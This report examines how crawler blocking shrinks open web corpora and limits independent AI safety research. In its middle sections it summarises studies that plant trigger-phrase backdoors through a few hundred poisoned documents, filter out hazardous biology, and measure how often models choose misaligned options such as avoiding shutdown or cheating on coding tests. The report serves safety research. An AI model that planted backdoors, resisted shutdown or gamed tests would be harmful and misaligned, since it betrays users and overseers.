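# Shrinking open pretraining data and the capacity of independent safety research

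## What is open pretraining data, and how does it become unavailable?

Open pretraining data is text that anyone can download and use to train a language model from scratch. Most of it comes from the public web through Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2007. University groups and non-profit institutes depend on this data because few of them could collect that much text themselves. Since 2023, a growing number of website owners have moved to keep their pages out of it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues documented this shift in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) by auditing 14,000 web domains.

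### Pretraining, tokens and midtraining

A language model learns by predicting how a text continues. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it processes a very large body of text, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) to give a higher probability to what actually came next. The model predicts text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,318 billion words and 3,059 billion tokens in the same collection, so a token is on average about three quarters of an English word.

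Many developers now add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality text with more mathematics and code. The term has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025), which uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, the final stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or carry out particular tasks. Others call it annealing, a synonym that also appears in *ReMiT* (2026). Midtraining is much smaller in scale than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. Pretraining the larger model took about 44 days and 5.5 trillion tokens, while midtraining took a day and a half, in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each.

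### From web page to corpus

CCBot, the program that fetches pages for Common Crawl, can find a local newspaper's article about a flood through a link elsewhere or a list that the newspaper publishes for crawlers. It may still never fetch the article. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the archive as a sample of the web that generally doesn't hold the whole of any site. If CCBot does fetch the article, Common Crawl publishes it in that month's snapshot. The August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages, about a third of them from addresses that CCBot had never visited before, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Each snapshot contains each page's raw HTML and, separately, a plain-text version.

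Developers process a snapshot before training on it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually full account of this processing. The team works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and built the FineWeb corpus from 96 snapshots.

They first extracted the text from the raw pages, because Common Crawl's own plain-text files kept too many menus and other boilerplate. Test models trained on the new extraction scored higher. They then used a blocklist to remove adult sites, kept only pages that a classifier rated as English with a score of at least 0.65, and applied a set of rules to discard repetitive or badly formed text. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

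The next step was deduplication, because the web contains many copies of the same text and each monthly crawl adds more. The team broke each document into overlapping runs of five words, turned these into numerical fingerprints, and aimed to find documents that were at least 75% alike, keeping one at random. Doing this across all 96 snapshots at once left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. When the team checked one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that deduplication had kept was worse than the rest, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. So they deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens but means that the flood article can appear in FineWeb several times, from different months. Further filters, such as one that removed pages where hardly any lines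 ended in a punctuation mark, reduced this to 15 trillion tokens. The team masked email and IP addresses before publishing the data.

Other teams have built corpora the same way but made different choices. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is the oldest still in wide use. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced it at about 750 gigabytes. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, later counted its tokens and found that the filters had removed nearly nine tenths of the English text in the original snapshot. Dolma, from the Allen Institute, mixes web pages with code, scientific papers, Reddit posts, public-domain books and Wikipedia, though about four fifths of its tokens still come from Common Crawl. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, published a raw pool of 240 trillion tokens,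 so that others could test their own filters, along with a finished corpus, DCLM-Baseline. To make DCLM-Baseline, they cleaned and deduplicated the text, then kept only the tenth of the documents that a classifier scored highest.

| Corpus | Web text from | Size in tokens | Tokeniser used for the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | one snapshot, April 2019 | 156 billion | spaCy | Dodge and colleagues |
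| Dolma | 25 snapshots, 2020 to 2023 | 3.06 trillion | Llama | Soldaini and colleagues |
| FineWeb | 96 snapshots, 2013 to 2024 | 15 trillion | GPT-2 | Penedo and colleagues |
| DCLM-Baseline | all snapshots before 2023 | 3.8 trillion | GPT-NeoX | Li and colleagues |

These sizes are only roughly comparable, because the teams used different software to split text into tokens. Penedo and colleagues count 172 billion tokens in C4, while Soldaini and colleagues count 175 billion. The corpora also change after publication. FineWeb now exceeds 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on a successor to Dolma that contains about 6 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 9 trillion.

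All of these are open corpora, in the sense that anyone can download and inspect them. This does not change who holds the copyright in each document, so the newspaper still owns its article about the flood. Openly licensed text is a much narrower category that includes only works in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them.

### How a site keeps crawlers out

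The oldest method is a small text file named robots.txt, which a website owner places at the top level of the site. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, devised the format in 1994, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. Three lines are enough:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /about/
```

The first line names the crawler. The second disallows every page, since every path on a site begins with a slash. The third allows the pages under /about/, because the longer, more specific match takes precedence. These rules apply only to the named crawler. An owner who wants to address all crawlers writes an asterisk in place of the name.

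Compliance is voluntary. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the text of the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advises owners who want protection to use a real security measure. Common Crawl follows the rules, so these three lines keep CCBot away from most of the site, but they don't stop a crawler whose operator ignores them.

Terms of service are legal texts written for people. They can draw distinctions that robots.txt cannot express, such as allowing academic but not commercial use, or search engines but not AI training. Most crawlers ignore them, as Longpre and colleagues observe, although a site owner may be able to rely on them in court. The same audit found that a site's terms and its robots.txt often contradict each other.

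With a network block, the server refuses the crawler's request. The server can recognise a crawler by the name it gives or by its IP address, and Common Crawl publishes the addresses of its crawler, CCBot. In *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) class robots.txt and terms of service as declarative mechanisms, which state a preference, and distinguish them from active ones such as blocks and paywalls. Several of the publishers, AI companies and engineers at the 2024 workshop expected "collateral damage" from active measures. Blocking Common Crawl can cause such damage because linguists, historians and AI companies all download the same files, so a newspaper that blocks CCBot to stop commercial training also shuts out the linguists and historians. In this report, "crawl restrictions" means all of these measures, whether or not compliance is voluntary.

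### Three kinds of loss

A crawl restriction stops new pages from being collected. If the newspaper blocks CCBot today, next month's article will not reach Common Crawl, and no later version of FineWeb or Dolma can get it from there. A large AI company may have other ways to get the article, since OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Penedo and colleagues say that so many datasets start from Common Crawl because running a crawler at that scale is expensive.

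Text collected long ago can also become impossible to host or share, usually because of a copyright complaint or the fear of one, and this has happened to some datasets. Other datasets leave out contested material from the start. Soldaini and colleagues excluded Books3, a collection of books that other developers had trained on, because it was at the centre of lawsuits. Losing a shared copy is a problem even when the instructions for rebuilding it are still available. The makers of C4 had published scripts for recreating the dataset, but running them cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues hosted a ready-made copy. A shared copy also lets two groups train on exactly the same text and compare their results.

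In the third case, a publisher blocks crawlers or puts its articles behind a paywall, and licenses them to whoever will pay. Common Crawl does not collect paywalled articles. A research group with money might buy a licence, but it could hardly include the articles in a corpus anyone can download, since that would give away what the publisher is selling.

Unavailable text is a different problem from text that researchers have but cannot afford to train on. Ettinger and colleagues had all the text they needed, but they estimated the computing cost of their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million, at two dollars per hour for each processor. Groups without that budget look to shared research compute, which is publicly or philanthropically funded computing power that researchers apply to use.

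### Why a block does not reach older crawls

Suppose the newspaper ran its flood article in 2019 and adds the lines against CCBot today. On its next visit, CCBot reads the file and doesn't collect the newspaper's pages. But the April 2019 snapshot was published years ago as a separate set of files, and it still contains the article. So do C4 and the copies of it that people have downloaded.

Common Crawl does not edit old snapshots. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a reply to an article in The Atlantic, the foundation explains that it stores its archives in an immutable format and cannot change the files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for removal, it drops the addresses from later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. The News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) complains that an opt-out list protects members only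 from future scraping, and that some of them sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier without result. The two sides disagree about whether Common Crawl has dealt honestly with publishers, but they hardly dispute that the old copies are still there. Common Crawl (2025) also published a list of the owners who had sent it legal opt-out requests, because many users of the archive did not know about them. The people who build corpora still decide whether to act on that list.

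A corpus can comply with robots.txt in two senses. C4 complies as of the time of crawling, because CCBot obeyed the robots.txt files it found in April 2019. Retroactive compliance also requires a team to look up the current robots.txt of every site in an existing corpus and remove the pages of sites that have since opted out. The result depends on the day of the check, so two teams that check the same corpus six months apart can end up with different corpora. Retroactive compliance also doesn't affect copies that others already hold.

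People disagree about whether researchers owe website owners the stricter kind. The argument for it is that most owners in 2019 had no idea that anyone would train a language model on their pages, so their silence is hard to read as consent. Participants at the workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan describe worried that an opt-out system treats content as free to use even when people wrote it before they had heard of such models. The argument against it is that the crawler followed every rule in force at the time, and that experiments are hard to repeat on a corpus that keeps shrinking. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether the earlier absence of a restriction amounted to consent.

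The distinction also matters for reading their figures. They report that 5 to 7% of the tokens in C4, Dolma and a third corpus were restricted by April 2024, meaning that the text came from sites that had by then fully closed themselves to at least one of the crawlers in the study. The text was still in the corpora. The compliance gap is the difference in performance between models trained with and without the text of sites that have opted out.

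### Independent researchers and the models they can inspect

Here, "independent researchers" means academics, non-profits and public institutes that study AI safety outside the companies that build the leading models. They are not entirely independent of industry. A company produced FineWeb, and people from Apple and the Toyota Research Institute helped build DCLM.

Many independent safety researchers work with models that others have trained. Some of these are open-weight models, such as Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download, usually without the training data. Li and colleagues could not report the number of training tokens for two of the models they compared, from Mistral and Qwen. A fully open model, such as Olmo 3, also comes with its training data and code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training.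 Anyone who downloads Olmo 3 and its corpus can trace a chain of reasoning in the model's output back to documents in the corpus. A fully open release therefore requires a corpus that the developer is free to publish, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can release the parameters even if it trained on text that it bought or prefers not to disclose.

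## Which safety experiments need a pretraining corpus?

Much safety research needs only a finished model. A researcher can download Llama and test whether it refuses dangerous requests, or whether a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) gets around the refusal. A finished model is also enough for much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between input and output, and for fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers train the model a little further on a small dataset. If Common Crawl closed tomorrow, this work could continue as long as developers kept releasing models.

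Other questions also require a searchable copy of the text that the model learned from. To show that a model has memorised a passage rather than composed something similar, researchers have to find the passage in the corpus. They also need the corpus to trace an ability to its source. A different corpus of the same quality wouldn't help with either task. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents. Short French phrases scattered through those documents were apparently enough, which only someone with access to the corpus could have worked out.

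Searching a corpus can't settle what caused a behaviour, though. Suppose a model makes sinister choices when it plays an AI system, and its corpus is full of stories about sinister AI. The stories may be the cause, but the model was also trained on everything else in the corpus. To find out, researchers have to train two models on corpora that differ only in those stories, then compare the models. They need a corpus they can edit, and it must be large enough to produce a model competent enough to show the behaviour. Shrinking open data threatens these experiments most directly.

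### Poisoned documents, tested at three levels

Research on data poisoning shows that what a group needs depends on its choice of method. Anyone can put text on the public web, so an attacker can try to plant documents in a future training corpus. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, which for a large model means an implausibly large number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number would be enough. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

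They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on half or twice that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each corpus to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents, but it did with 250 at every model size, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

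Full runs were too expensive for the many variations the team wanted to try, such as spreading the poisoned documents out or bunching them together. Instead, the team resumed training from a checkpoint of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model that the non-profit EleutherAI had released with its code, its checkpoints and the saved state of the training software. The backdoor in these runs switched the model's output from English to German. The team also fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 and, through OpenAI's public interface, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In full training runs, resumed training and fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

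That agreement suggests that a cheap experiment can sometimes replace an expensive one, which is good news for groups that can't afford full runs. But establishing this took full runs, which were also the only way to test whether bigger models trained on bigger corpora need more poison. The study also has a narrow subject, gibberish, which is easy to measure and does little harm. Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for still larger models or more dangerous behaviour, and post-training removed the backdoors that the team planted during pretraining.

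Javier Rando, who had posts at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the more expensive from-scratch experiments with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. The cheaper Pythia experiments ran on publicly funded British computers. Anthropic attributes the small scale of earlier poisoning research to the computing power that pretraining takes, and doesn't mention a shortage of text.

### Removing a subject from the corpus

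Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo the safety measures its developer added at the end of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would better resist such tampering if its training data had never covered a dangerous subject. The team, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered web corpus, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The models differed in what the team had removed from the data before training.

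As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge they used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that borders on weapons research but is harmless in itself. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter then looked for these terms in every document in the corpus and flagged those that contained at least two. This is a simple text search, so it runs cheaply on ordinary processors, and it cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents at once.
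2. A small classifier, which the team had trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the flagged documents and let through those that only dealt with ordinary biology. This took less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model.

The team filtered the data for one set of models without the second stage, removing every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. For another set, it added the second stage only for the midtraining data, where filtering removed 4.96% of documents. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

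The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading. A model could score 46% on the original biology test by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also wrote a version that never shows the model the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models scored no better than chance. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing post-training defences. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles was enough to undo those post-training defences, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing biology knowledge.

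A filtered model can still use a passage that someone puts in its prompt, so a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. None of the defences worked when the team combined such passages with further training. The team also concedes that 10,000 steps of further training isn't very much, because anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands, and it expects good training text to be harder for an attacker to get. Filtering seems to work for precise facts, which come from a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. The team also tested another group's models, which were trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist further training any better than unfiltered ones.

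The models were weak for their size because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the standard biology test, and spent the rest of its computing budget on filtering experiments. The team also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology, but this failed to improve on filtering and often raised the scores. The team published its models and training mixes but withheld the text that the filters removed.

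A filter that works on whole documents can throw away a long article because of one paragraph. Rathi and Radford tried removing individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb rich in educational pages, aiming to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier labelled the medical tokens. In one version, these tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

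With medical tokens blanked out, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole medical documents were removed instead, the figure was about a 30th. Both kinds of filtering were more effective in larger models. The token-filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions while still answering others, whereas a model trained without medical documents began to refuse harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

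The gain requires more from the corpus, because the researchers have to read and edit it token by token. In early experiments, even their largest models learned too little medicine from the ordinary version of FineWeb to show whether removing the medical text made any difference. A safety experiment can therefore fail for lack of text on one subject, even when the corpus has plenty of tokens overall.

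### Changing what the corpus says about AI

The pretraining data of language models includes many descriptions of AI, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on how AI systems might deceive their makers. Some researchers suspect that a model draws on these descriptions when it has to act as an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. The team, mainly at Geodesic Research, a small research group in Cambridge, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of DCLM and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The models differed only in the text about AI they were trained on.

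The unfiltered model started from a checkpoint that the *Deep Ignorance* team had already trained, which saved one full training run. For a second model, filtering with a list of terms removed most text about AI (9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining documents). Two more models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which other language models had written in forms such as news stories, research papers and film plots. The AI systems in these documents faced a temptation, and they behaved well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

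The team then asked each model questions that described a short scenario and gave two options, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents covered their scenarios. Another 1,503 came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, questions covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
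|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, and adding good examples reduced them much more. Adding bad examples had little effect, and none on the held-out questions. After all four models had gone through the same post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered one. Oddly, the model with the bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a tendency may be easier to correct once a model has seen clear examples of it, but they don't test this. On ordinary benchmarks, the models with good examples scored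 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average.

The model may have acquired a better disposition, or it may have just learned how to answer this sort of question. The held-out questions only partly resolve this, since the same language model wrote them in the same two-option format, also from writing on AI safety. The filtering result is less open to this doubt, because neither model in that comparison had read any synthetic documents. But a model that has read almost nothing about AI may miss what makes the misaligned option tempting, and then its choice is weak evidence of how it would act if it understood. Each condition also had only one run, because the team lacked the resources to repeat runs that took about 20,000 processor-hours each.

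OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the question on a stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. OpenAI fine-tuned one copy on 230,000 of the published documents about good AI and another on the same number about bad AI, and left a third unchanged. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not safety training, which could have blurred the comparison. On the original questions, the three came out in the expected order, though closer together. On a varied set of chat tests, the two fine-tuned copies behaved alike on all but two, and did at least as well as the unchanged copy. On tests of the model as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the averages didn't differ significantly.

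That is serious evidence against the simplest reading of the Cambridge result. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI added its documents after pretraining and used about 340 million tokens of them, roughly a sixteenth of what the Cambridge group spread through its full runs. OpenAI lists earlier insertion and other kinds of documents as things to try. An outside group would need a pretraining corpus to try earlier insertion.

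### Does the change have to come early?

Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only during midtraining gave most of the benefit. They also took a model that had finished midtraining and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them synthetic, which is less than a five-hundredth of a full run. After post-training, it made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents from the start. For questions of this kind, a group can start from a released checkpoint and doesn't need the web corpus.

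Later work by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), complicates this. They used a Swiss public supercomputer to train 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, the successor to Dolma. They had a language model add short first-person comments to about a tenth of the documents, judging the content by a written set of values. They then post-trained the assistant to speak in the same voice. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only at the end. This isolates timing better than the Cambridge comparison, where the early version had also used more text.

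Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks, but less well for values. On moral dilemmas that the comments had never addressed, the model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments, which did no better than a model without any. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. Here too, each condition had a single run, and the advantage on the dilemmas depended on matching the post-training to the comments. Minder and colleagues also had to infer the models' preferences from the probabilities of the two options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

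These results are consistent with OpenAI's if late training mostly changes behaviour closely related to the text it uses, while early training affects a wider range of behaviour. The evidence for this is thin because OpenAI tested only late insertion, and Minder and colleagues used different documents and tests. But if the gap between early and late training widens with scale, small experiments will understate it, and researchers will need larger corpora to see it.

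In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues at Tsinghua University found another benefit of starting early. They split each document in a 100-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu into passages of up to about a hundred words. After each passage, they inserted a short verdict from a small safety classifier on whether it was safe. The idea is that a model trained on such verdicts throughout pretraining will also check its own answers. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model trained to give verdicts only in post-training, but the model trained early also raised slightly more false alarms.

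The habit held up well when attackers could fine-tune the model only through a company's service, where the company can mix in safety examples and prompt the model to give its verdict. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning succeeded in 7% of attempts with those protections and 79.5% without them, as with any downloaded model. So the method gives little protection to open-weight models, the case that filtering out biology text was meant to address. Larger models may also not need a full pretraining run to learn the verdicts. Models that learned them only in post-training caught up somewhat at larger sizes, and Li and colleagues suggest that adding verdicts to a later part of the corpus might preserve much of the benefit.

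### What could have gone ahead without a web corpus?

A company with its own crawler could have run any of these experiments. Whether anyone else could have run a given one depends on what the experiment required of its text.

| Experiment | What it needed from the text | Possible without a downloadable web corpus? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, full runs (Souly and colleagues) | Up to 260 billion tokens of ordinary text | Yes, with any other large corpus |
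| Removing biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | A realistic mixture with the unwanted science in it | Hardly |
| Removing medical tokens (Rathi and Radford) | Plenty of medicine and biology, in text the team could edit | Perhaps, with open scientific papers |
| Removing text about AI (Tice and colleagues) | What people actually write about AI | No |
| Adding good examples of AI (Tice and colleagues) | A competent model to start from | Mostly, from a released checkpoint |
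| Early or late comments (Minder and colleagues) | Varied documents, many of them harmful, from the first token on | Hardly |
| Safety verdicts (Li and colleagues) | A wide range of contexts | In part, in an artificial world |

The poisoning study is the easiest to move to other data, because its clean text only had to be plentiful and reasonably normal. Its Pythia experiments still depended on a public corpus, since resuming a training run faithfully means continuing with the same kind of data. The comparison of training with and without ordinary writing about AI is the hardest to move, because that writing was what the experiment tested. Synthetic documents can't replace it, since they would contain a language model's approximation of what people say about AI. If newspapers and forums disappear from new crawls, a later version of this experiment will test a less representative sample of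 the discussion.

The biology experiment is harder to judge. A group could assemble and filter a corpus of public-domain books and open scientific papers. This would show whether filtering works on that corpus, but developers need to know whether it works on the messy web text they train on, where a dangerous fact may appear in a forum post or a badly scanned manual. Minder and colleagues similarly needed a corpus that contained harmful text, because comments on harmful documents were half of their intervention. Their classifier marked 5.5% of the tokens in their sample as harmful, and a cleaner corpus would probably have given them less to comment on.

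*Beyond Safe Data* includes an experiment that used no web text, which shows how much researchers can study with an artificial corpus. Li and colleagues invented a small world of drugs and health effects, described it in about 2.5 billion tokens of templated sentences, and trained models with 135 million parameters on them. A model in this world may say what a drug does, even if the effect is harmful, but it must not name a drug that would cause a given harm. After the team deleted every sentence of the forbidden kind, the model could still work out the answers from the permitted sentences, and it gave them in 31% of attempts when an attacker supplied the first words of its reply. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect stopped this almost completely, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. With safety verdicts, attacks succeeded in under 8% of attempts and accuracy stayed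 at 75%.

The team knew every fact in its world, so it could be sure that the model had inferred the forbidden answers rather than read them. It couldn't have been sure of this with a web corpus. But the experiment can't show how often real text allows such inferences. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* evidently couldn't reconstruct much specialised biology from the remaining text, and only an experiment with a realistic corpus could have shown that.

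Tice and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that their paper would not have happened without the organisations that publish open training software and data, because they would have had to scrape a corpus themselves. A larger company might have done similar work in private. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, several leading developers had already mentioned filtering harmful text out of their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the removal worked.

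## How much of the web is closed to research crawlers?

Experiments that need realistic web text mostly start from pages that CCBot collected for Common Crawl, so the important figure for independent researchers is how much text sites block CCBot from collecting. Published figures run from about 5% to more than 40%, but some are shares of sites, others are shares of tokens, and several cover only publishers or very popular sites. Many also count a site as closed if it blocks any AI company's crawler, even when CCBot can still collect every page.

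### The 2024 audit

Longpre and colleagues made the first large measurement of crawler restrictions in *Consent in Crisis*. They used C4, Dolma and RefinedWeb, three corpora built from Common Crawl. From each corpus they took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens, about 3,950 in total because the lists overlapped. They drew another 10,000 at random from the 10.1 million domains that all three corpora share. They traced the domains' robots.txt files and terms of service back to January 2016, using monthly copies from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

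A domain counted as restricted if its robots.txt fully shut out at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The share of tokens in the three corpora that came from restricted domains rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7% by April 2024. Among the domains that supplied the most text, the share rose from less than 3% to between 20 and 33%, with C4 at about 28%.

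Restrictions began to rise right after OpenAI introduced its crawler, GPTBot, and Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that site owners can block to keep their pages out of training for Google's Gemini models. Most of the newly restricted text came from sites that already blocked crawlers from some directories.

A far higher share, about 45% of the tokens in C4, came from sites whose terms of service ruled out crawling or use for AI, though this estimate could be off by some 15 percentage points either way. Most crawlers ignore such terms, so Common Crawl has not lost this text, but its owners might object to its use. Longpre and colleagues also found that sites whose terms allow non-commercial use often have a robots.txt that shuts crawlers out, and they suspect that many of these owners never meant to exclude academics.

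Extending the trend statistically, the paper projected that by April 2025 fully restricted sites would supply another 2 to 4% of all tokens in the three corpora, and another 7 to 11% of the tokens from the largest domains. It also projected that terms of service would restrict a further 6 to 10% of all tokens.

### How much of this Common Crawl lost

The audit's main figures overstate the loss to Common Crawl, because they count a site as restricted even if it blocked only OpenAI. In C4's largest domains, sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens, while sites that blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, supplied 13.3%. Less than half of the restricted text was closed to Common Crawl. If the same ratio held across all of C4, Common Crawl lost access to between 2 and 3% of the tokens. However, 83.4% of sites that blocked at least one other organisation also blocked Common Crawl.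 This percentage and the token figures could both be right if the percentage counts sites rather than tokens and a few very large sites blocked only OpenAI.

The Apertus project, which built a family of fully open models, later measured the loss by removing the text from its own training data. Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes this process of retroactive compliance. The team ranked domains by how much text they supplied to FineWeb and to FineWeb-2, its multilingual counterpart, and took the top million from each list. In January 2025 they fetched the current robots.txt of every listed domain they could still reach. If a site blocked any of eleven AI crawlers, or used an asterisk to block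 all crawlers, they removed its pages from every snapshot since 2013.

| Corpus | Tokens before | Tokens after | Loss | Removed text from sites that block GPTBot | Removed text from sites that block CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (English) | 4.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 8% | 83% | 65% |
| FineWeb-2 (multilingual) | 47 trillion | 45 trillion | 4% | 67% | 52% |

The English loss of 8% is within the 7 to 11% range that the audit's forecast implied by April 2025, although the two teams checked different lists of crawlers. The 8% figure is probably a slight underestimate, because the Apertus team kept text from sites whose robots.txt they could not fetch and from sites outside the top million. In the multilingual corpus, the losses were mainly in widely used European languages.

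The last two columns come from separate counts of removed text for each crawler. They imply that honouring blocks of CCBot alone would have removed about 5% of the English tokens and 2% of the multilingual ones. This estimate is rough because the English counts cover only 6.7 billion characters, a tiny part of the 400 billion tokens removed, so they presumably come from a sample. The counts also don't show how much text came from sites that use an asterisk to block all crawlers, including CCBot.

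### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, fetched the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025. These sites account for about 95% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser. Of these sites, 9.5% disallowed CCBot and 10.6% disallowed GPTBot, compared with 4.0% for Google's search crawler. Only 55.6% of the sites had a robots.txt file, and a site without one has stated no objection to any crawler.

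The IPTC, a standards body for the news media, reports a much higher figure. Its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a monitor published in 2026, found that 41.3% of sites in a sample of 504 publishers block CCBot. This figure describes the press, not the web as a whole. The IPTC kept publishers that block its own crawler in the sample, since leaving them out would have removed those most likely to object. CCBot is the most widely blocked of the 63 crawlers it tracks, ahead of GPTBot at 38.1%. One possible reason is that some newspapers have licensed their articles to OpenAI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti name Le Monde and The Wall Street Journal among those that allow OpenAI's crawlers and block others.

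Other research crawlers are blocked less often. In IPTC's sample, 16.7% of publishers block AI2Bot, the Allen Institute's crawler, and 10.6% block one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. Some site owners may not object to these crawlers, but many have probably never heard of them. Longpre and colleagues give the same explanation for the low figures they found for smaller AI companies. A research institute that runs its own crawler may therefore collect some pages that CCBot cannot, at least until more owners block it.

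The newest survey is Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, from September 2026. Zyte sells web-scraping tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary crawling has become difficult. It checked 11,100 popular sites and found that 12.7% block at least one AI crawler by name, including 7.3% that block CCBot. Another 27.2% use an asterisk to block all crawlers, which brings the total to 39.9%. Counting the sites that block all crawlers would raise the share closed to CCBot from 7.3% to about a third.

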